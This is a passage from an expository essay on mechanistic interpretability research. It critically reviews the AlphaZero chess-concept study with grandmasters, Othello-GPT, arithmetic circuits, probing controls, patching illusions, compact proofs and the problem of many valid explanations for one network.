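Schut and colleagues looked for useful concepts by testing whether a weaker network could learn them from examples. They collected other positions in which the same direction separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one, and called these prototypes. The weaker network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some prototypes, then tested it on the rest. This test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

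As a control, the researchers trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It improved less than the student trained on prototypes, which suggests that the prototypes had something useful in common. But the student trained on prototypes also did better on random positions, so the prototypes seem to have taught it something about good play in general as well as any particular concept.

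The test also doesn't show that AlphaZero uses the direction *v* to choose its moves. The researchers used *v* to select the positions, but the student learned from AlphaZero's moves.

The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network, and found the main directions in which the activations varied in each set. They then tried to rebuild *v* from each set of directions:

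novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

The filter kept a concept if this number was positive regardless of how many directions were used. It removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter.

Some independent evidence suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack. In layer 19, activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games. A wider range of positions does not explain the difference, because the raw positions from AlphaZero's games varied in slightly fewer directions than those from human games (728 against 730).

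However, the filter compares games, which are only a rough measure of what players know. Grandmasters may know an idea and reject it, or calculate it in lines they never play. The concepts also came from AlphaZero's games, so they may be easier to reconstruct from those games than from human ones. A positive score is therefore weak evidence that people lack the concept.

### The grandmaster study

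Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, for a study in three phases:

1. Each player solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts.
2. They studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines.
3. They solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and last phases and did not tell the players which ones shared a concept. The players had a fixed amount of time to learn the concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the player found AlphaZero's move.

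| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The paper gives the fourth player's improvement as 6 points, which would be right for 7 of 16.)

In one puzzle, the grandmaster used White's ninth move to put a bishop on e3, a natural square that helps to control the centre. AlphaZero moves the bishop to g5 first. Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. White has taken two moves to reach e3, but the pawn on h6 weakens the protection around Black's king. Four moves after playing the bishop to g5, AlphaZero gives up its queen for only a knight and a bishop. White is better after this exchange because the pawn is on h6, and would be lost if it were still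 on h7.

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero's line begins with a quiet queen move to d2 and later sacrifices a pawn in front of White's own king. The grandmaster missed this line too. After seeing it, the player called the queen move "useful" because it stops one of Black's knight moves and protects a pawn, but described the later pawn advance as "not natural". Other comments on the puzzles included "something new" and "very complicated". The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterward.

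### Did the players learn the concepts?

All four players improved, but the third solved only two more puzzles and the fourth only one more. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. If improvement and decline were equally likely for each of the 10 concepts that changed, 8 or more would improve about one time in 18.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make luck a very unlikely explanation. That standard error looks too small. The 13 results include 8 gains and 2 losses and add up to a gain of 11 puzzles, so they must vary enough to make the standard error at least 0.3. The average gain would still be larger than chance would usually produce, but the evidence is much weaker than the published standard error suggests. The results also come from only four people, so they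 are not fully independent.

Even if the gain is real, the players may have learned to look for stranger moves in general rather than learning the concepts. The puzzles came from positions where strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, and the answers often went against normal human principles, so studying a dozen of them could have this effect on anyone. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but argue that top players are less likely to be affected because they already look for non-obvious ideas.

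Schut and colleagues describe no control group for the grandmasters, so their study cannot separate learning a concept from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. Some players could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, then solved the same final puzzles. The study used this kind of control for the student network. It would have been especially useful for the grandmasters because the network taught with prototypes also improved on random positions.

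A player can learn AlphaZero's style without getting better at chess. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero several times and compared its replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and two others gave a different reply nearly as high a probability, although many experts consider the moves equally good. In a puzzle with several good moves, a player could therefore score better just by guessing which one AlphaZero prefers.

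Other researchers cannot repeat the extraction on the same network, because DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code or games. Schut and colleagues published the study's puzzles, so researchers could still run a larger trial with a control group. Schut and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept.

### Concepts without names

The researchers found it hard to say what the concepts are. They describe the one behind the bishop and queen puzzles as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and defensive goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces. This description would fit many good moves. They also admit that it may not be clear what the two positions have in common, or what makes them examples of one distinct concept.

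The researchers tried to clarify the concept by measuring how the direction representing it relates to known concepts. They found links to gaining space and to recapturing pieces, but these links do not give a rule for recognising the concept in a new position.

Chess coaches often teach with sets of puzzles on one theme, and a student who solves new puzzles on that theme has learned something even if they can't name or explain it. The final phase of the study tested players this way. A stricter test would ask players to sort a mix of positions by concept, since a general taste for unusual moves would not help with that.

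The grandmasters already knew the ideas in the puzzles, such as provoking a pawn move and sacrificing a queen. Schut and colleagues suggest that people and AlphaZero differ in which ideas they treat as relevant to a position, and that AlphaZero gives less weight to keeping valuable pieces. On this reading, the grandmasters lacked a sense of when to combine familiar ideas. This claim is more modest than saying that AlphaZero has concepts outside human knowledge, and it fits the players' comments better.

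*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) tests whether a verbal explanation of a chess move captures a reusable idea by scoring how well the patterns it describes carry over to new positions. Language models did poorly when asked directly, often relying on superficial features of the board. A method called BinProp, which looks for properties that appear after one move but not after another, nearly tripled the models' average score. BinProp compares lines of play, so it could usefully describe AlphaZero's choices without showing that the network represents them in the same terms.

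## Why were researchers' first hypotheses wrong?

When later work overturned an early explanation of a network, the original measurements were usually still correct. For example, linear probes could not read black and white discs from Othello-GPT, and the small networks that add did place numbers on circles. The mistakes came from what researchers assumed before they measured or concluded afterwards. Seven causes recur, and the table lists the main ones in each case.

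| Case | Expectation or first account | Later finding | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT's board | Black and white, in a nonlinear code | Mine and theirs, in a linear code | Observer's terms |
| Othello-GPT's moves | Work out the board, then apply the rules | Many local rules, and some legal moves appear before the board | Familiar method, single mechanism |
| Addition on a circle | Networks add angles | Many networks average points | One network design, ambiguous evidence |
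| Clock and Pizza | Two algorithms | Possibly two versions of one | Implementation taken for algorithm |
| Combining permutations | Matrix multiplication | No full multiplication needed | Ambiguous evidence |
| Sums in language models | Column addition or memorised answers | Many partial rules, some of them periodic | Familiar method, single mechanism |
| Months in Llama | Movement around a circle of 12 | An ordinary sum, then a conversion | Ambiguous evidence |
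| Leela's chess moves | Shallow pattern recognition | Look-ahead in difficult positions | Too little structure |

(Jenner and colleagues treated the chess question as open, so the table gives the view that earlier evidence favoured.)

### Labels that suit the observer

Researchers choose a probe's labels before they know what the network represents. For Othello-GPT, they labelled the discs black or white. A poor choice of labels can go unnoticed because a flexible probe can compute those labels from what the network does represent.

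Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can do by itself. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising them word by word. The researchers then calculated

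selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. The hidden layer therefore added almost nothing on the real task but made the probe much better at memorising. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second. Barez and colleagues still recommend control tasks as a baseline in their 2026 survey.

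A control task can show that some of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning, but it can't supply better labels. For Othello-GPT, the better labels came from studying when a single neuron was active. However, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that people who look for a pattern in the inputs that activate a component may project their own concepts onto it. Nanda's team guarded against this by testing the new labels with probes and edits to the network's activations.

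### Methods people already know

Suppose a light is off and someone receives a list of instructions, each either "flip the switch" or "leave it alone". Most people would go through the list in order and keep track of the light. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on many tasks like this, in which each step changes a state according to a fixed rule. The transformers learned to give the right states with far fewer layers than steps, so they could not have followed the list one step at a time. A single layer can be enough for the light, because attention can add up the flips and the MLP layer can check whether the total is odd.

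Researchers similarly assumed that Othello-GPT would replay the game and that language models would carry digits. Correct answers don't reveal the mistake, because the familiar methods would produce them too. Comparing the number of steps a method needs with the number of layers in the network can reveal it, as it did for long games of Othello. But carrying digits in a short sum takes only a few steps, so researchers had to look inside the model.

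Liu and colleagues also found that their transformers' shortcuts often failed on sequences longer than those in training, whereas a person who updates the light one instruction at a time can use the same method on a longer list.

### Several mechanisms that add up

Researchers may stop looking for other mechanisms once they find one that contributes to an answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that language models recall facts by adding the contributions of several mechanisms, none of which is sufficient alone. Earlier studies missed some of these mechanisms because they examined a narrower set of components and prompts. Language models seem to do arithmetic in a similar way, with many weak rules supporting the same answer.

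Overlapping mechanisms also make ablations misleading. In the experiments in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), researchers removed one attention layer from a language model as it recalled a fact, and another attention layer then contributed more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found partial, noisy compensation of this kind across ordinary training text, even when researchers removed a single attention head. A researcher who judges a component only by the damage its removal causes will tend to underestimate it.

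Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these backup components do not switch on after the damage. They were already pushing against the signal, and removing the signal releases them. To test this, the researchers asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the total effect on the answer. They then changed those neurons' signal in steps, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through zero to its opposite (λ = −1). At each step, they measured how much other components contributed to the right answer, and fitted the formula

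contribution = *own* + γλ

For example, if *own* is 1 and γ is −3, a neuron lowers the right answer's score by 2 in the normal model but raises it by 1 when the signal is gone. An ordinary ablation compares only those two points, so it could make the neuron look like a backup that had just switched on. A real switch would cause a jump between those points, but the contributions followed nearly straight lines. Of 81 components, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those opposed the signal.

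Ahmad and colleagues picked components whose outputs favour or suppress words for truth or falsehood, so these proportions may not hold for other components. Their method is still a useful check, because changing a component gradually, or removing several at once, shows more about how components work together than removing them one at a time.

### Evidence that fits more than one explanation

Circular embeddings are equally consistent with the Clock and Pizza algorithms, and a circular representation of months is consistent with both moving around the calendar and ordinary addition. For permutations, Chughtai and colleagues mostly repeated the kinds of tests that had supported angle addition in Nanda's network, but Stander and colleagues later argued that a different algorithm would also pass most of them.

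Even interventions can be ambiguous. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden neurons. Suppose the network should output its input unchanged, and that it computes

output = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

Neuron *h*₃ holds the input and alone produces the output. Neuron *h*₁ also holds the input but has no effect on the output, while *h*₂ could affect the output but is always zero. If a researcher runs the network on 1 and copies in the sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ from a run on 3, patching along this direction raises the sum from 1 to 3 by adding 1 to each of the two neurons.

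| Run | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Input 1, with *h*₁ + *h*₂ from input 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The patch activates *h*₂, a pathway the network does not normally use. The output therefore changes exactly as it would if the network used this direction, although neither neuron normally contributes to the output.

Researchers disagree about whether unused pathways explain misleading patches in real language models. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose a check that doesn't depend on the answer. They compare the effect of patching one part of the activations with the effect of patching all of them. The full patch transfers only what the network itself computed. The effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the full patch, so one part can have a larger effect than the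 whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction.

Researchers found that patching a learned direction could change a model's output much more than replacing the whole input when they had trained the direction to make the desired answer as likely as possible. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, patching one such direction just before the output changed the model's judgement of a film review three times as much as replacing the entire review. Most of this excess disappeared when they instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input, and the same happened across 14 models. A large effect from a learned patch may therefore come mostly from how researchers trained it.

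Other comparisons can expose different kinds of ambiguity:

- **A random network.** *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain scan of a dead salmon that seemed to respond to photographs of people. It lists several interpretability methods that give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, and recommends running each analysis on such a network too.
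- **An unrelated task.** *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that removing the attention heads and MLP layers most important for one task damaged unrelated tasks about as much. The damage alone therefore cannot show that a component belongs to a mechanism for the first task.
- **The input text.** Garg re-examined probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's activations. They were 94–98% accurate, but a simple classifier that saw only the text of the conversation reached 92–98%.

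These comparisons can rule out trivial explanations. To choose between two serious ones, researchers need a measurement whose result would differ depending on which is true. Zhong's team made such a measurement when they checked whether the correct logit depended on the distance between the inputs.

### One design or one training run

Nanda's team checked the circle method in five networks, but all five had the same design, and the later dispute over the Clock was about the effect of changing attention. The training data can also matter, as it did for the Othello network trained on championship games.

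Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that a finding can generalise in some respects but not in others. For example, two models might each have a component that does the same job, but in different layers. Trott studied attention heads that attend to the previous token in four Pythia language models with between 14 million and 410 million weights, using nine training runs for each model. These heads tended to emerge at about the same time, after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied much more, especially between models of different sizes. The study measured only where the heads attend, so it does not establish that they all do the same job.

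A result may also depend on the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits, sets of components and connections meant to explain how a model does a task. The researchers changed surface features of a task, such as its complexity, without changing the task itself. A circuit found on one version also explained the model's behaviour on the other in fewer than half of the pairs they tested.

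Researchers can retrain a small network from new starting weights and change one design choice at a time. Doing this with a large language model would cost too much, so they usually compare models that companies have already released. These models differ in size, training text and design all at once, which makes it hard to tell why their mechanisms differ.

### Different parts, possibly the same algorithm

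Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and treat every difference as a new algorithm. It is hard to judge which differences count. For example, researchers have disagreed about whether the Clock and the Pizza are two algorithms or two versions of one.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler example. They gave five Pythia models sequences such as A B C D, followed later by A B C, and the models had to continue with D. They used an automated method to search for the circuit behind this ability, with common tokens in some searches and rare ones in others. The searches found 75 circuits. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and used partly different connections, so it looked as if the models had a separate mechanism for rare tokens.

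But when the researchers tested each circuit on the other kinds of token, the extra connections helped there too. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with equally common tokens also produced different circuits, so the method seems to pick one of many sets of connections that work equally well.

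A transfer test like this is useful only if it can detect real differences. To check that it can, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from a memorised table after another. This time the circuits differed in what they did as well as in their parts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that models do use different circuits for different wordings of the same task. A difference in parts therefore doesn't show whether two circuits function differently, and researchers have to test whether one can perform the other's function.

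### Too little structure

Some first hypotheses underestimated what networks had learned. Heuristics seemed enough to explain how the chess network Leela chooses moves, and a line seemed enough to represent numbers. Such errors can go unnoticed because a simple description often matches a network well on ordinary inputs.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers to close brackets in sequences such as ( [ ] { }, where the missing bracket is a round one. They then simplified the vectors that determine where the second layer attends, keeping only the few directions in which they varied most. With four directions, the simplified network made almost the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original remained nearly perfect but the simplified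 network often gave different answers, so anyone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated what the original had learned.

Simplifying a network can improve its performance rather than reduce it. When Friedman and colleagues made each position attend to a single earlier bracket, the simplified network did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than those in training.

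Directions in which a network's activations vary little can still matter. In one example from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a network recognised both an easy feature and a hard one. When only the two directions with the most variation were kept, it still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to beat chance on the hard feature.

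Researchers can catch these errors by testing a simple description of a network on inputs where the description is most likely to fail. Jenner's team did this by choosing chess puzzles that a weaker network could not solve.

### Why training favours unfamiliar methods

Column addition suits people because it breaks a sum into steps small enough to do mentally and leaves a written record that a teacher can check. Networks work under different constraints, so the methods that suit them can look strange.

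One transformer layer can compute thousands of weighted sums at once, but multiplying two activations is harder, at least in the small networks that add numbers by representing them as points on a circle. The Pizza algorithm uses only the easier operations. Weight decay may favour circles because they are compact.

The number of layers also limits how many steps can follow one another. A person who follows eight instructions makes eight updates, but Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can do the same job in three rounds. It first works out the combined effect of instructions 1 and 2, of 3 and 4, and so on, all at the same time, then combines the pairs into fours and the fours into a single group of eight. Sixty instructions would take six rounds. In this construction, the number of neurons grows with the square of the number of possible states. That is easy for a light with two states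 but impossible for all the positions on an Othello board, so Othello-GPT must rely on something else, such as rules that are usually right.

Finally, a network can train successfully without learning a method that people can understand. A few thousand overlapping rules can score as well as a simple procedure, even if some of them make mistakes that later layers correct, as in Othello-GPT.

Under other conditions, networks learn more familiar methods. When Liu and colleagues let transformers output each intermediate state and biased their attention toward recent ones, the transformers learned to work step by step. The networks that play Sokoban run the same layers repeatedly, and they extend their plans one square at a time. These conditions can narrow the possible methods, but they rarely leave only one. Both the Clock and the Pizza avoid carrying, for example, and researchers still had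 to look inside the networks to tell which one they used.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

In all of these cases, later evidence counted against an expectation or an earlier account. These cases leave out the guesses that turned out to be right, so they don't show that researchers' first guesses are usually wrong.

Publication can skew the record further, since an unexpected algorithm makes a more interesting paper than a confirmed guess. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) reviewed abstracts in a neighbouring field, the use of machine learning to solve equations about fluids. Of the 232 that mentioned positive or negative results, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative ones. In interpretability, a confirmed guess and a surprising discovery would both count as positive, so the studies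 most likely to go unpublished are those that found no clear algorithm.

Two other research habits may hide wrong guesses. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers usually go through several hypotheses but publish only the final one, so a mechanism they seem to have predicted may have come after several failures. They also tend to choose tasks that are simple to define and study, which the paper calls "streetlight interpretability", and their first guesses may do worse on more ordinary tasks.

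Some mechanisms were much what one might expect. Neurons that detect curves could help a network recognise objects, and researchers found them in image networks. They confirmed their account of one curve detector by replacing its parts with simple handmade ones. Researchers have also found induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated phrase, in models of many sizes. Trott notes that keeping track of earlier sequences is an intuitive way to predict the next token. Researchers still debate how much these heads contribute to a model's broader ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

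To estimate how often first guesses fail, researchers would have to choose tasks without knowing which would give interesting results, write down their guesses before analyzing the networks, and publish every outcome. Psychologists adopted similar rules after many of their published findings failed to replicate.

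## How can researchers tell that a revised account is right?

Researchers reached their revised accounts in four different ways, each of which produced a hypothesis that needs further tests. Nanda relabelled the Othello discs after noticing a neuron that tended to respond on every other move. Researchers inferred the circle method for addition from a spectrum in which only a few frequencies stood out. Zhong's team found the Pizza algorithm after two predictions of the Clock failed, and Anthropic's researchers traced 36 + 59 in Claude without proposing an algorithm first. Such a trace depends least on what researchers expect, but they still have to label its parts and can mislabel them. A failed prediction is evidence against the old account but doesn't show which new one is right.

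The table lists five such tests, with the most demanding last.

| Test | What success counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A new prediction | Accounts that predict something else | Accounts that predict the same thing |
| A targeted intervention | The network holds the information but ignores it | The edit works through a route the network never uses |
| Rival formulas for the same outputs | The formula that fits worse | Different steps that lead to the same outputs |
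| Many training runs | A quirk of one network | A mistake repeated in every analysis |
| A proof of accuracy from the explanation | Gaps that matter for accuracy | Other explanations that support an equally good proof |

A prediction is most useful when it doesn't also follow from rival accounts. Stander's team took the effects of its interventions on permutation networks as evidence that the networks used cosets, but Wu and colleagues found effects in the same direction in a network that could not have been using cosets.

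Interventions have a similar weakness. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common interventions often push activations into states the network doesn't reach by itself. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if the edit activates a hidden pathway, like the normally silent neuron in the three-neuron example. Grant and colleagues adapted a training penalty that keeps edited activations closer to natural ones, which makes misleading edits less likely but does not rule them out. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason, so researchers have no known answers against which to check a method for detecting the misleading ones.

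The result can also depend on how researchers intervene. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with samples from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits appeared up to 85 percentage points more accurate when they kept every outgoing connection of the circuit's components than when they kept only the connections in the circuit. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) proposes that researchers state which inputs and interventions a score averages over, then calculate how much the score could vary by chance. In Asiaee's examples, this confirmed some high scores but showed that some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

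When researchers compare formulas, the one that fits a network best can describe steps the network doesn't take. The Clock formula was the better fit for the Pizza network that Yip and colleagues studied, and they had to examine the network's neurons to find out why.

Repeating an experiment helps less if researchers use the same measurements each time. Zhong's team had trained many networks, but the split between Clocks and Pizzas came into doubt only when Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured something else.

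### Turning an explanation into a proof

A good explanation of a network should let researchers predict its accuracy without running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers each had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and they averaged 99.92% accuracy.

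The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, so 40 gets about 12 times as much as 38. It then copies the numbers it attends to, and the largest one dominates the output.

Checking every possible list would take nearly 17 million runs. The researchers needed fewer because they used the fact that attention computes a weighted average to prove that a network gets a list right if it gets certain simpler lists right. Each simpler list contains the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For the list 12, 40, 7, 25, each simpler list contains 40, 25 and at most one of 12 and 7.

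Shorter proofs rely more on the explanation. For example, attention depends mainly on a number's size and hardly at all on which number comes last, so a proof can skip many combinations of the two. The proof has to assume the worst case for the network's accuracy wherever the explanation doesn't specify what happens, so the guaranteed accuracy drops if the explanation leaves out something important.

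| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check only the simpler lists | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the attention rule | 70.2% | 2 million |

The first proof gives the best guarantee even though it requires no understanding of the network. Researchers therefore have to judge a proof by its length as well as its guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

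Gross and colleagues found some evidence that the guarantee measures how well the explanation fits. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose attention followed the size rule more closely. But a guarantee can also be low because the proof uses loose estimates. Without one technique for estimating the worst case of a sum, the 70.2% guarantee in the table fell to 34.9%.

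Small errors are a more serious obstacle. In these networks, the size rule was about 620 times as strong as the next pattern in the attention calculation. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix in that calculation separately, the guarantee became worthless, because they had to assume in the proof that the leftover errors would combine in the worst possible way. The errors mostly did not combine that way in the real networks, but the researchers suspect there is often no short explanation of why. This could make the method hard to use on networks with many layers. Researchers have since extended it to an MLP layer and to networks that combine permutations, but these networks are still small.

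### Thousands of explanations for one network

Passing a test is weaker evidence for an account if many incompatible accounts would pass it too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such accounts of a network that computes the exclusive-or of two inputs. One algorithm for this checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1, then whether only the second is.

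The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for the researchers to try every circuit. They followed two strategies that are common in interpretability:

1. **Find the circuit first.** They deleted neurons and connections in every combination and found 85 circuits that still made no errors. They then tried to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings, which makes about 45,500 explanations.
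2. **Start with an algorithm.** They listed 56 formulas for exclusive-or, chose two algorithms to test, and searched the activations for each one's intermediate values. They tested every match by swapping activations between inputs. The search found 159 matches with perfect scores, and both algorithms had some.

The problem grew with network size. When the researchers increased the hidden layers from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% did under the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to four gates.

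These counts probably exaggerate the problem for studies like those of Othello-GPT. Exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so a perfect score is weak evidence for an account. An account of Othello-GPT has to fit thousands of positions. The counts also treat two circuits as different if they differ by a single connection. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger networks may behave differently, but argue that someone would have to demonstrate it. They also found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

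*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* studied pretrained language models. It took groups of neurons that seemed to support a model's answer to a question and tested every subset of each group. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Any test of whether a network follows an algorithm depends on the translation between activations and the algorithm's variables. For the board in Othello-GPT, a simple linear translation was enough. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the translation can be as complicated as researchers like. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network, under five assumptions:

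1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions matter most. Because the activations in a layer still identify the input, a complicated translation can use them to work out what the algorithm would answer after an intervention. It can then choose activations that make the network give that answer, which means that the translation, not the network, is in effect running the algorithm.

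This also happened in practice, even without the fifth assumption. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". Their algorithm first checks who the giver is, then names the other person. They trained a neural network to translate between this algorithm and the Pythia language models, and the algorithm matched the models perfectly, even those with random weights, which cannot do the task.

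In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, the most complex translation fitted almost perfectly throughout training, even though the model only started to learn the task around step 3,000. A linear translation fitted almost perfectly only once the model was fully trained.

### Limits on the translation

Researchers could respond by allowing only simple translations. The linear one seems more trustworthy because it followed the model's actual progress more closely, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument. The linear translation also sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so it may have been solving part of the task itself. They recommend using linear translations when researchers have reason to expect linear representations, and otherwise weighing a translation's accuracy against its complexity.

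Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that stores a variable from an algorithm in a nonlinear form, though some small recurrent networks do. This is a reason to try linear translations first, but they may not be enough. Most of the revised accounts of Othello-GPT and of arithmetic in language models use linear directions or individual neurons, so the theorem is less of a problem for them than for an account that needs a neural network to do the translation.

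Two papers from 2026 show more precisely why the translation needs limits. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proves that without restrictions on the translation, any two circuits with spare components would count as having the same interpretation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* notes that even when a network and an algorithm agree under every matching intervention, this agreement may not show where the network represents each variable. To locate the variables, the translation has to assign each one a separate block of activations.

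### Predictions beyond the original data

A translation that performs the computation itself should fail on inputs it was not fitted to. When Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the match was poor. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect translation exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned one will work on new inputs.

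Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense even if the translation between the algorithm's variables and the network's internal activity is very complicated, because the translation still lets researchers control the network. But they argue that a good explanation should also let researchers predict what the network will do in new situations. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether both pairs have the same relation. If the child really does this by comparing the pairs, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear translations helped predict a language model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as one that gives a price in a different currency.

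Some of the revised accounts have passed tests of this kind. For example, Feucht's team used probes trained only on plain sums to change Llama's answers about months, though not on every question. Probes that had merely memorised the plain sums would not be expected to work on months at all.

### Living with several explanations

Researchers could also accept that more than one account may be right. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* argues further that comparing interpretations at all requires accepting some non-uniqueness, since one circuit can have a valid description at each of several levels of detail.

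Accepting more than one explanation is reasonable if they agree on whatever someone wants to predict or control, and recent results differ on how often they do. Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits were largely interchangeable, although the test could have missed accuracy differences of a percentage point or two. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) ran a similar check on its own set of circuits and found that they were not interchangeable. The study is about explanations that people file as evidence. The choice between such explanations matters more than it would in physics, because two circuits that behave differently cannot both be relied on to predict what the model will do.
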